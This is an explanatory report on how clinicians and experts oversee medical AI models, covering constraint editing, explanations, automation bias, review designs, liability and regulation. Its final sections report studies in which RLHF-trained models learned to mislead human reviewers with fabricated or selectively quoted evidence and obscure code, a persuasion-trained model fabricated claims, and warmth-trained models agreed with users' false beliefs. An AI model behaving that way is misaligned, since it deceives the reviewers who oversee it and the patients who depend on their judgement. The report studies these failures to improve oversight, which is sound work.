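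*GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presents a program for redrawing the curves and illustrates it with the pneumonia data and an imagined doctor. The curve for age rises from −0.4 for patients in their 20s to 0.5 for those in their 90s, then drops past 100 to the level of someone about 30 years younger. The doctor selects the curve above age 98 and clicks a button that raises the last stretch to the level just before it. The selected part covers 28 of the 5,000 test patients. The model now wrongly predicts death for two patients who survived, which lowers its accuracy by 0.0004.

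Twenty-eight patients are too few to show whether the sharp drop in predicted risk is real. Very old people may have unusually good genes, or the model may have fitted noise. A doctor who is unsure risks little by treating a 101-year-old as no safer than a 99-year-old.

She then changes the score for asthma from −0.2 to 0, which raises the predicted risk of death for an otherwise average patient with asthma from about 9.1% to 10.9%. Asthma no longer lowers the predicted risk, but it doesn't raise it either, even though doctors consider it a danger. She could set the score above zero, but she can't work out how high from the records, because they include too few asthma patients who went without intensive care.

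### Rules and penalties

Experts can also supply a general rule, such as a monotonic constraint requiring that risk never fall as age rises. One way to apply this constraint to a finished curve is to average neighbouring values that are in the wrong order. If four equally large age groups have scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, the corrected scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7.

Models built from hundreds of decision trees have no separate curves to redraw, so developers enforce the experts' rule during training by rejecting any branch that would break it. For neural networks, *DIM* (2025) adds a penalty to the training error whenever the output goes against a trend experts have chosen. It reports up to 30% lower squared error and suggests that the penalty keeps the network from fitting noise.

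With images, an expert can mark regions that should not matter, and training then minimises

prediction error + λ × (sensitivity to the marked regions)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This could discourage a network from using a hospital's metal token. It would not stop the network from identifying the hospital in other ways, and Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an X-ray were enough for that. The penalty also enforces the expert's mistakes. If a pathologist had marked the fat around bowel tumours as irrelevant, the Graz model might never have linked it to early death.

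### Constraints that cost no accuracy

In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) tested model constraints using the records of 85,432 patients treated for prostate cancer. The models predicted whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment. Without constraints, they sometimes predicted better survival for a more advanced tumour.

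The team surveyed five clinicians about how each feature should affect survival. Based on the answers and further discussion, they chose nine features, including age, tumour stage and PSA, for which an increase should never raise predicted survival. Models with and without these constraints both had an AUC of 0.77 on the full data. The constraints improved performance when the team trained models on only 100 or 200 patients, but made no visible difference with larger training sets.

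Vallon and colleagues then reversed all nine constraints, so that the models had to treat older age and more advanced cancer as good for survival. Performance was significantly worse at every training size, so the direction of the constraints mattered and the clinicians' knowledge was broadly right. But because the team reversed all the constraints at once, the result can't confirm each one separately. A single wrong constraint among the nine might reduce accuracy too little to notice.

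The constrained and unconstrained models gave different predictions for the same patients, even with large training sets. When two models are equally accurate but disagree, it is reasonable to use expert knowledge to choose between them.

Clinicians had much more trouble recognising from the explanations that the constrained model was better behaved. Six clinicians each compared the two models on 36 patients, using bar charts of the five features that most influenced each prediction. They preferred the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), no better than chance. Vallon and colleagues emphasise the more encouraging result that clinicians were more likely to choose the constrained model when the two explanations differed more.

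Clinicians could state the rules when asked directly, but could not tell from a single patient's chart which model followed the rules. This is probably because the chart shows how much tumour stage contributed to one man's prediction, but not what the model would predict if his cancer were more advanced.

In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested a model that predicted whether bladder cancer would return. They made one feature worse at a time for each patient and checked whether the predicted risk fell. It fell in 74.3% of tests when they raised the tumour stage, and in 90.2% when they added carcinoma in situ, a flat but aggressive form of the cancer. Standard accuracy measures and feature importance charts had not revealed this problem.

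The model had learned the pattern from data on 435 patients. The cancer returned in 45.1% of those with the earliest stage of tumour and in 28.4% of those at the next stage. As with asthma, this is probably because doctors treated the more dangerous cancers more aggressively.

Constraints removed every reversal, and the AUC was 0.723 with them and 0.718 without. However, the constrained model almost stopped using stage, which dropped to 17th of 18 features in importance, instead of learning that a higher stage is worse. It reached the same accuracy using the other features, some of which may carry part of the same pattern, since they included whether the patient had received certain treatments.

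The clinicians' expectation may also have been too broad. Abbas and colleagues cite evidence that, under a modern drug treatment, stage predicts whether bladder cancer will progress and kill the patient, while earlier recurrences and the number of tumours predict whether it will return. If so, doctors would be right that a higher stage is more dangerous but wrong to expect it to lead to more recurrences. Equal accuracy does not show whether that expectation is correct.

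### Engineers who made their model less accurate

During an earthquake, wet ground can lose its strength and slide sideways, often towards a river. In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) trained an additive model to predict where this would happen, using data from 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. In the trained model, very shallow groundwater and very strong shaking lowered the predicted chance of sliding, the opposite of what engineers expect. Only 21 training sites had water within 0.7 metres of the surface, and two of them had slid, so there was little evidence for the groundwater result.

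The researchers selected the points on the groundwater and shaking curves that made physical sense and fitted smooth S-shaped curves to them. They replaced the curve for distance to the river with a hand-drawn step and changed parts of the terms for pairs of features. Accuracy on the test sites fell from 80% to 75%, and the AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. The edits corrected 56 predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong.

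| Effect of the edit | Sites that slid | Sites that did not slide |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before, right after | 35 | 21 |
| Right before, wrong after | 31 | 78 |

One of the predictions that the edit made wrong was for site 2639, which is 90 metres from a river and shook hard but did not slide. The original model scored the combination of shaking and distance at −3.7 and correctly predicted no slide, while the edited model scored it at +3.2 and predicted one. Hsiao and colleagues still prefer the edited model's reasoning. They suspect that something the model had no data on, such as soil type, held the ground in place, which would mean the original model was right for the wrong physical reason.

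If so, the strange curve was a stand-in for soil, and the edit removed information that was useful in Christchurch. In a city with different soil, the original curve could mislead and the edited one might do better. The study measured the edited model's loss of accuracy on only one earthquake. Testing both models on another would help show whether the edited one is more reliable, which for now is a prediction from physics.

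The prostate team probably avoided such a loss for two reasons. Their constraints agreed with the broad trends in their data, whereas the engineers' expectations conflicted with the Christchurch data. The prostate team also trained their models with the constraints in place, so the models could adjust how they used other features, while the engineers changed a finished model without retraining it.

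### Real effects that look like mistakes

A strange curve in hospital data often reflects how doctors treated patients. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, and a standard intensive-care score is based on the assumption that more of it always means more risk. In the records of 76,540 hospital stays, Lengerich and colleagues found that the risk of death was highest at 3 to 5 milligrams per decilitre and fell sharply above that. Use of continuous dialysis, which cleans the blood, rose steeply at 3 and again at 6.

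The sickest patients probably survived more often because they received dialysis. Forcing predicted risk to keep rising with creatinine would make the model safer for deciding who needs care, since it would no longer treat severe kidney failure as a sign of lower risk. It would also hide a sign that patients with somewhat lower creatinine might benefit from dialysis. Lengerich and colleagues did not test such an edit, and they caution that only new studies can establish whether the treatment thresholds caused these patterns. *Neural Additive Models* (2020) describes similar jumps in risk at blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, probably where doctors start stronger treatment.

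The imagined doctor in *GAM Changer* may have erased a clue of this kind. After fixing the curve above age 100, she smoothed out a jump of almost five percentage points in the predicted risk of death between ages 86 and 87. Caruana and colleagues had suggested that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, though they also thought the jump could be an artefact. If doctors do treat these patients differently, a hospital would want to know.

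A real physician made similar choices in Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), *Interpretability, Then What?* The model predicted which of 26,564 children would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its risk curve dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors were waiting to see whether drugs would lower the fever. The physician flattened the dip so the model would not make these children look healthier than they were.

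But the team kept another surprising pattern, in which risk was lowest when a child breathed about five times a minute less than the official normal rate. They reasoned that healthy adults breathe more slowly than the official range implies, although the patients were children. Whether experts keep a strange pattern can depend on whether one of them thinks of an explanation for it. The editing program saves the original model and a history of the changes, so a hospital can use the edited version for patients and still investigate what the experts removed.

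### Choosing explanations because they look right

Developers can also leave the model alone and choose the explanation method whose output experts find most convincing. In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) argue against this. They cite a review in which plausibility was the most common criterion for judging new explanation methods, used by 62 of the 181 papers that measured their quality.

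In their example, a model is right 90% of the time, and the most plausible explanation method makes doctors accept 5% more of its predictions than the next best method does. Out of 1,000 predictions, doctors accept 50 more. If the explanations look equally convincing for right and wrong predictions, 45 of those 50 are right and five are wrong.

Along with the five extra errors, the doctors gain 45 correct answers. They are better off if they would have judged fewer than 45 of those 50 cases correctly by themselves. But a hospital could get the same benefit by telling doctors to accept more of the model's advice, without showing them any explanations. An explanation is worth adding if it helps doctors accept right predictions and reject wrong ones, and none of the formats that Xu and colleagues tested on lay people did both.

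The argument is stronger when the purpose is to find a model's faults. A developer who chooses explanation methods by how plausible they look will discard one whose heat maps expose a shortcut, such as the metal token, and keep one that highlights the lungs. Jin and colleagues look more favourably on training the model itself to use features that experts consider relevant, provided its predictions improve along with its explanations. Like such training, the asthma edit changed how the model scored patients, whereas a more convincing heat map would leave the model unchanged.

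The counterargument is that even a faithful explanation doesn't help if nobody can use it. People judge one another's explanations partly by whether they make sense, and a doctor who can't interpret a heat map will ignore it or guess. Jin and colleagues accept plausibility as a possible means of making explanations useful, but not as the goal.

Much of this disagreement disappears once we separate whether an explanation is easy to understand from whether it agrees with the reader's beliefs. For example, a radiologist needs to hear the explanation "The model used the metal letter in the corner," which is easy to understand but medically absurd.

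Developers can test whether an explanation method is useful by counting doctors' decisions on right and wrong predictions separately. Suppose a model makes 900 right predictions and 100 wrong ones. With one method, doctors accept 95% of both kinds, so they reject 45 right predictions and accept 95 wrong ones, for 140 errors. With a second method, they accept 92% of the right predictions and 50% of the wrong ones, so they reject 72 right predictions and accept 50 wrong ones, for 122 errors. Ranking the methods by how often they convince doctors would put the first method ahead, even though it leads to more errors.

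## Which ways of organising review reduce these errors?

A hospital can also change how people review the model and its explanations without changing either. Researchers have tested some of these changes on reviewers, but others are still mostly proposals.

| Change | What it targets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the model's answer | Automation bias | Randomised experiments |
| Show when the model is unsure | Automation bias | Early results from one study |
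| Leave out the explanation | Persuasive wrong advice | Randomised experiment outside medicine, mixed results within it |
| Plant known errors | Unmeasured error rates | Common in research; routine use is a proposal |
| Change the disputed feature | Mistaken beliefs about the model | Tests on models, not on reviewers |
| Add reviewers from other disciplines | Shared blind spots | Proposal |
| Follow up overruled cases | Wrongful rejection | Research on old records; routine use is a proposal |

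### Judging before seeing the model's answer

Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants in their dermatology experiments to one of two orders. Some diagnosed each photograph alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The others saw the suggestion from the start, then reconsidered after it disappeared.

The team called people "deferential" if they got cases right only when the AI did. Seeing the AI first raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 percentage points, though this could be due to chance. Among physicians, the rise was largest, at 19.0 points, in those who read written rationales.

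But the order made no clear difference to final accuracy. The confidence intervals rule out a gap of more than about three points for lay people, but the gap could be as large as nine for physicians. Deferring to an AI that is right in about ten of 12 cases can prevent errors as well as cause them, which may be why accuracy barely changed.

The count of deferential physicians can also include people who did not know the disease. A physician with the group's unaided accuracy who ignored the AI would have a 78% chance of missing both of two cases that the AI got wrong, and so of being counted as deferential. The result is only suggestive evidence for asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis first, though Xu and colleagues call it "clear evidence". In Pesapane's mammography experiment, radiologists who had already given the correct rating still switched to the model's wrong one about a third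 of the time.

Recording the reviewer's first answer, the model's answer and her final answer also lets a hospital see whether she dropped a correct diagnosis or never had one. Only dropping a correct diagnosis can be automation bias. Judging first does not help when the reviewer and the model share a blind spot, because her own answer is already wrong before she sees the model's.

### Showing when the model is unsure

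At the December 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America, Manisha Bahl of Harvard Medical School and her colleagues presented a system that sorts a mammography model's predictions into three zones. The system labels some predictions reliable positives and others reliable negatives, and advises radiologists to rely on their own assessment for the rest.

*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a mean sensitivity of 95% with this system (the article's summary gives 93%), compared with 73.3% for standard AI and 61.7% for unassisted reading. Negative results were correct 94.6%, 71.1% and 66.4% of the time, respectively. Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly.

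These measures of diagnostic accuracy do not show how often radiologists followed a wrong prediction, or whether the zones made them less likely to, so the effect on automation bias is still unknown. The test must also have contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does. In Norway's programme, about eight women in 1,000 had a cancer that doctors found at screening or before the next round. At that rate, a reader with a sensitivity of 61.7% would be right about roughly 99.7% of the women she cleared, compared with 66.4% in the test. Bahl says the system needs larger reader studies and tests in more varied populations.

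Any benefit from the labels depends on how reviewers treat the cases labelled reliable. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and a reviewer without the labels catches half of them. The system then labels 60 of the errors uncertain and 40 reliable. If she now catches 70% of the first group and 30% of the second, she misses 46 errors, down from 50. If she trusts the reliable label so much that she catches only 10% of the second group, she misses 54.

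A model that relies on a hospital's metal token may be very confident, so its worst errors could be in the reliable zones. Showing a confidence score doesn't seem to be enough on its own either. The lay people in Xu's study saw the model's confidence with every diagnosis, and wrong advice still misled them.

### Leaving out the explanation

MIT Solve runs competitions for ventures that tackle social problems. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested how people used GPT-4's advice while screening 48 entries to Solve's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. The 228 screeners included 72 experts, defined as Solve's staff, sponsors and reviewers. Screeners made some decisions without AI help, some with only a recommendation to pass or reject the entry, and some with a recommendation and written reasons.

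Screeners were nine percentage points more likely to reject an entry when they had AI help, with or without written reasons. The reasons made no difference when GPT-4 recommended rejection on a factual criterion, which a screener could look up. On criteria that called for personal judgment, screeners followed the advice 12 percentage points more often when it came with reasons. Experts and other screeners responded similarly.

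*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the 3,002 decisions, found that people made better decisions with AI recommendations than alone, whether or not the recommendations came with reasons. Adding reasons made screeners more likely to follow the AI but did not improve their decisions. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a version that is less favourable to explanations. That version concludes that only recommendations without reasons improved decisions, because screeners who were given reasons followed more of the AI's mistaken rejections.

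In this experiment, a rejection counted as mistaken if an independent panel of experts disagreed with it. Nobody knows which ventures would have succeeded. If the panel undervalued an unconventional idea, a screener who rejected it was counted as correct. The experiment can therefore show that written reasons persuade people, but not whether those reasons correct or reinforce what experts already believe.

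The researchers think screeners read the reasons instead of checking the entry. This fits the eye tracking in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), where participants looked more at the explanations and less at the shift plan when explanations appeared. However, they did not accept more of the advice, so less checking need not lead to more agreement. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* adds that people are more likely to engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many just accept the AI's answer.

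In medicine, the case for leaving explanations out is weaker. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the clinicians in Xu's study did best with only the AI's prediction. They gained about eight points less with written rationales, but the confidence interval runs from 21 points less to four points more. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 82.7% with explanations and 79.9% with only the AI's prediction. Thirty-four improved with explanations, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

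Removing explanations would also remove a way to find a model's shortcuts. A hospital could instead withhold explanations from the radiologist who decides each case and give them to a separate team that audits the model, as the two dermatologists audited the skin-cancer classifiers.

### Planting errors to measure each reviewer

To know whether any of these changes works, a hospital needs to know how often each reviewer wrongly accepts outputs and how often they wrongly reject them. It needs both rates because a warning about AI might reduce wrongful acceptances simply by making the reviewer reject more of everything. Ordinary work seldom reveals either rate, because nobody knows at the time which outputs are wrong, but the hospital can measure both by planting cases with known answers.

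*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) offers a useful design, although the reviewers it tested were AI systems. In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommends a restaurant to someone who has listed several requirements. In one version the restaurant meets every requirement, and in the other it fails exactly one. The reviewer always has the customer comment that reveals the failure, so mistakes can't be due to missing information. A hospital could similarly take old X-rays from patients whose later diagnoses are known and pair them with a right or a wrong output.

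To reveal a blind spot that reviewers share, the planted cases can't just be random errors. They need to include wrong outputs that look familiar, such as a collapsed lung diagnosed from a chest tube, and right outputs that look strange. If specialists invent these cases, they will leave out the ones they all get wrong. A better source is old cases in which the outcome contradicted the specialists, such as interval cancers that a model had marked and readers had dismissed. If reviewers miss the same planted cases much more often than independent errors would predict, they may share a weakness, though some of those cases may be hard for everyone.

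The test has to be fairly long. A reviewer who accepts three of ten planted errors could have a true acceptance rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. If she accepts 30 of 100, the range narrows to 21% to 40%. But planting that many errors could make her more alert or suspicious than she would be with the model's ordinary output.

### Changing the disputed feature

Suppose a radiologist suspects that a model detects collapsed lungs from chest tubes, while her colleague thinks it detects the trapped air. They can test this by erasing the tube from the image and running the model again, instead of arguing over the heat map. DeGrave and colleagues did something similar when they swapped the markers on COVID-19 X-rays.

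Reviewers can test written rationales in the same way. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) changed the factors that eight language models had cited as their top three reasons and measured the effect on the output. When the models recommended an advisor, the factors they cited most often were close to those that most influenced the output. When they screened prompts for risk, the category they cited most often was not the most influential. The paper advises treating an explanation as "a set of testable claims".

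This kind of test can correct a reviewer who is wrong about what the model uses, but she still needs to check the feature against outcomes to know whether it is valid.

### Reviewers from other disciplines

Adding reviewers from other fields can help catch what specialists all tend to miss. A radiographer who takes X-rays all day might recognise a machine's characteristic border before a radiologist does, and an engineer might recognise the traces of image compression. As in the earlier worked example, even a less accurate outsider can help if her errors are independent of the specialists'.

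In the MIT Solve study, written rationales swayed experts and other screeners to a similar degree. Reviewers from different backgrounds may therefore defer to the same fluent rationale even when they know different things. Asking each reviewer for a judgment before they see the rationale or one another's opinions would help keep their errors independent.

Adding reviewers also produces more false objections. If six people each independently object to 5% of sound outputs, at least one person will object to about 26% of them. An objection should therefore lead to a quick test, such as erasing the disputed feature, rather than automatic rejection.

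### Following up the cases that reviewers overruled

A hospital could check its own vetoes against later diagnoses, as the London screening study did, but each reviewer's score would be rough because it would rest on few cancers. The 22 London readers worked in pairs and overruled the AI on 2,400 women, so each took part in about 218 vetoes on average, only eight or nine of which concerned women with cancer.

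A faster way is to give an extra test to some of the patients whose flags readers overruled. A random tenth of the London vetoes would be 240 women, about nine of them with cancer, though a single test would not find every tumour that appeared over the next three years. Hall's magazine, Diagnostic Imaging, also covered a study presented at the RSNA meeting of women with negative mammograms whom an AI rated as high-risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an additional MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among the others. A risk rating differs from a flag that a reader has dismissed, but the study shows how a hospital might check a model's warning without waiting years.

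The hospital has to follow up the model outputs that reviewers accept as well as those they overrule. If it scores reviewers only on the outputs they overrule, a reviewer can get a perfect record by never overruling the model.

### Rules that assume review works

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration regulates much diagnostic software as medical devices. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that makes recommendations to clinicians, provided they can independently review the basis for a recommendation and do not have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so an X-ray model is not exempt just because it provides a heat map. The exemption matters more for software that uses patients' records and gives its reasons in writing.

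In its 2022 guidance on this exemption, the FDA warned that a single recommendation is more likely to cause automation bias than a list of options. The January 2026 revision gives developers more freedom to offer a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The review requirement remains because it comes from the law itself.

A clinician who can review the basis of a recommendation may still miss an error in it. In the JAMA trial, heat maps did not clearly protect clinicians from biased models, although that trial tested explanations of images, which the exemption does not cover. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased. Clinicians who do not know this have little reason to look for bias, however clearly the software explains its recommendation.

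Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, overrule it and stay aware of automation bias. The article has no similar provision about wrongly overruling a correct output. Awareness of this bias may also not be enough, since planted errors still misled physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

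Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires two competent people to confirm each match separately when an AI system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. This guards against one person's slip, but less well against a mistake that both learned in their training.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's July 2026 article "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

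### Blame for disagreeing with the model

A reviewer may expect more trouble for overruling a model than for following it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes mock malpractice cases first published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain that an AI had flagged, and 72.9% of mock jurors sided with the patient. Only half did when the AI had also missed the bleeding, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In a similar case, the radiologist missed a lung cancer that the AI had flagged, and 78.7% sided with the patient.

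A radiologist who dismisses a correct flag may miss a patient's disease, while one who accepts a false flag usually causes only an unnecessary test. Fear of a lawsuit could therefore lead radiologists to dismiss fewer correctly flagged cancers but recall more healthy people. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, worries that doctors will order unneeded scans to protect themselves.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge a fictional doctor whose cancer patient came to harm. An AI had recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had followed or rejected the advice. The table shows how reasonable participants found the doctor's decision on a scale from 1 to 7.

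| People judging | Followed standard advice | Rejected standard advice | Followed nonstandard advice | Rejected nonstandard advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

Doctors who rejected an AI's standard advice and those who followed its nonstandard advice both gave a nonstandard dose. US adults and German physicians judged the second group more favourably, so the AI's advice seems to have partly protected those doctors from criticism. The German physicians' view matters because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

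Doctors fared worst when they rejected advice that matched standard practice. This could discourage specialists from objecting to wrong answers that look familiar, which they already find hard to catch.

Hospitals and courts can reduce this pressure. In the case where the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleeding, telling mock jurors how often the AI wrongly cleared patients lowered the share siding with the patient from half to a third. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged another case, in which a radiologist missed bleeding that the AI had flagged. The patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). Nearly 75% of participants blamed the radiologist if she had read the scan only once, after the AI's alert, compared with 53%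 if she had also read it beforehand. Reading the scan before seeing the AI's alert may therefore protect the radiologist in court even when it does not help the patient.

In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such a law would give reviewers another reason to agree with the model, unless it also protected doctors who reasonably overrule the AI and turn out to be wrong.

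## Can specialists oversee systems that are better than they are?

A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the AI's answer will notice when the two disagree. But if the AI is right more often than she is, the error is more likely to be hers. If she overrules the AI every time they disagree, the hospital's final readings will be only as accurate as her own. To improve on the AI, she has to recognise the smaller number of disagreements in which she is right.

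### Where systems are ahead, and where they are not

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company's diagnostic system solved 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials solved 36%. Both worked through a simulation, asking questions and ordering tests. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%. Park's 2026 report for the Korean news site iNews24 adds that there were 304 hard cases, and that physicians who couldn't look anything up solved 22%.

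A hospital would normally give such cases to specialists. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that the test did not include specialists working together, so it can't show that the system beats the people best placed to oversee it. The simulation also did not show whether patients would do better, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

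Experienced specialists slightly outperformed the best AI model in a study of skin lesions that Anriot and colleagues published in *JAMA Dermatology* in 2026. The study included 652 physicians and 1,117 cases, according to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*. Experts with more than ten years' experience diagnosed 74.2% of cases correctly, according to the abstract on cancer.fr (2026). The best AI model scored 72.2%, about the same as physicians with three to ten years' experience and better than those with less. The physicians took the tests between March 2023 and August 2025, so newer models may have closed the two-point gap.

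The AI models did better on the simpler task of telling benign lesions from malignant ones. In *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, McNulty (2026) reports that the models correctly cleared 94% to 97% of benign lesions, while clinicians accepted more false alarms to avoid missing cancers. A dermatologist could therefore score lower than a model overall and still catch some of the melanomas it misses.

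### Improving an answer instead of writing one

A specialist who could not have produced an answer may still see what is wrong with it. OpenAI tested something close to this with HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic medical conversations that it built with 262 doctors. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors improved the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than doctors' answers. OpenAI found that doctors who edited the newer models' answers no longer improved them.

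That result concerns average scores on a kind of writing that doctors rarely do. A physician who removed a dangerous error from one answer could cancel out that gain in the average by shortening ten others, because the scoring also rewarded completeness. GPT-4.1 also did the scoring, although it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another.

Lack of time does not seem to explain the doctors' lower scores. On HealthBench Professional, a harder successor, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians. Doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. But about a third of the test's examples came from doctors who had searched for the models' weaknesses. People who write worse answers than a model may still be good at finding questions it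 answers badly.

### What an objection is worth as a model improves

Suppose experts object to 60% of a model's invalid features and 30% of its valid ones. The table shows what happens when they review 1,000 features from each of three models.

| Share of features that are valid | Objections to invalid features | Objections to valid features | Chance that a feature is valid despite an objection |
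|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 33% |
| 80% | 120 of 200 | 240 of 800 | 67% |
| 98% | 12 of 20 | 294 of 980 | 96% |

The experts are equally skilled in every row. Because they object to valid features half as often as to invalid ones, an objection halves the odds that a feature is valid. For the second model, the odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1. For the third, they fall from 49:1 to about 25:1, so the feature is still almost certainly valid. Grandmasters who passed over AlphaZero's moves were probably in a similar position, rejecting moves that were still likely to be good.

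More objectors would help. Four independent objections would reduce the odds from 49:1 to about 3:1, but objections from people with the same training count for less because their errors are correlated.

If a hospital rejected every feature that drew an objection, it would lose about 25 valid features from the third model for each invalid one it removed. That makes sense only if using an invalid feature does more than 25 times as much harm as losing a valid one. Testing the disputed features would be better if each test takes little work. The hospital would need about 26 tests to find each invalid feature, which is reasonable if a test means erasing a chest tube from an image, but not if it means following patients for three years.

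The strongest reason to keep listening to experts is that a rare model error can do great harm. A doctor who raised 25 mistaken objections to the pneumonia model before she noticed the asthma pattern would still have been worth consulting.

The calculation also assumes that experts keep noticing 60% of the invalid features as the model improves. That rate may fall, because developers fix the errors that reviewers find and leave the ones that look right. If experts objected to only 30% of the remaining invalid features, the same rate as for valid ones, an objection would give no information about whether a feature was valid. Below 30%, an objection would be evidence that the feature was valid.

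### Training a model to look right

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers with high predicted ratings. This method rewards an answer for seeming correct to the rater, whether or not it is.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of RLHF on reviewers. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs to solve problems. The researchers trained the first model in two ways, once on ratings of similar arguments and once on the general preferences of chatbot users. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, because that was roughly how their reviewers judged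 programs. Reviewers then judged outputs from before and after the training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after | Change in overall approval (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 |
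| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 |

The models' accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. In the first row, reviewers objected to 59% of wrong answers before the training and 35% afterwards. If they also objected to 30% of right answers both times, then before the training an objection would have roughly halved the odds that an answer was right, but afterwards it would have lowered them by only about a seventh.

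Before the training, the question-answering model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer, which made the error easy to spot. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented or selectively quoted evidence was more convincing. The programming model's code became harder to read, so reviewers relied more on tests they wrote themselves, and some wrong programs passed all of those tests. Reviewers still put in the effort, spending slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540).

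When the team instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models gave more correct answers and misled reviewers far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

The reviewers were ten university students with programming experience and 35 people hired online, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students. The models were small and dated from 2023. Specialists with more time might have caught more errors. But if specialists supplied the ratings, a model could get high ratings by giving reasons that fit what their field teaches. Training could then produce the errors that specialists find hardest to see. Wen and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

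Later experiments give mixed results on how training affects persuasion. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded a model only for changing a listener's belief. On tests named after the Old Bailey, the model made about one fabricated claim per game at first, and more than six after 100 training steps with listeners set to be stubborn. That reward is cruder than human approval, because a human rater can penalise a lie she notices.

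*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) found less reason to worry about preference training. Training a model on persuasive text made it change people's attitudes more (a modest effect of 0.30 standard deviations), but further training on preferences added nothing measurable. However, the study did not measure whether people accepted wrong answers.

A model can also mislead a reviewer by agreeing with her. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared ordinary models with versions trained to sound warmer. The warmer versions' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher on plain questions and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief. If a radiologist says she suspects pneumonia, such a model may give reasons to diagnose it, and she may take them as independent support.

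### Debate, critiques and smaller parts

AI systems might also help reviewers find other AI systems' errors. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Proponents hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had people judge debates about a passage they were not allowed to read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the passage nor a debate.

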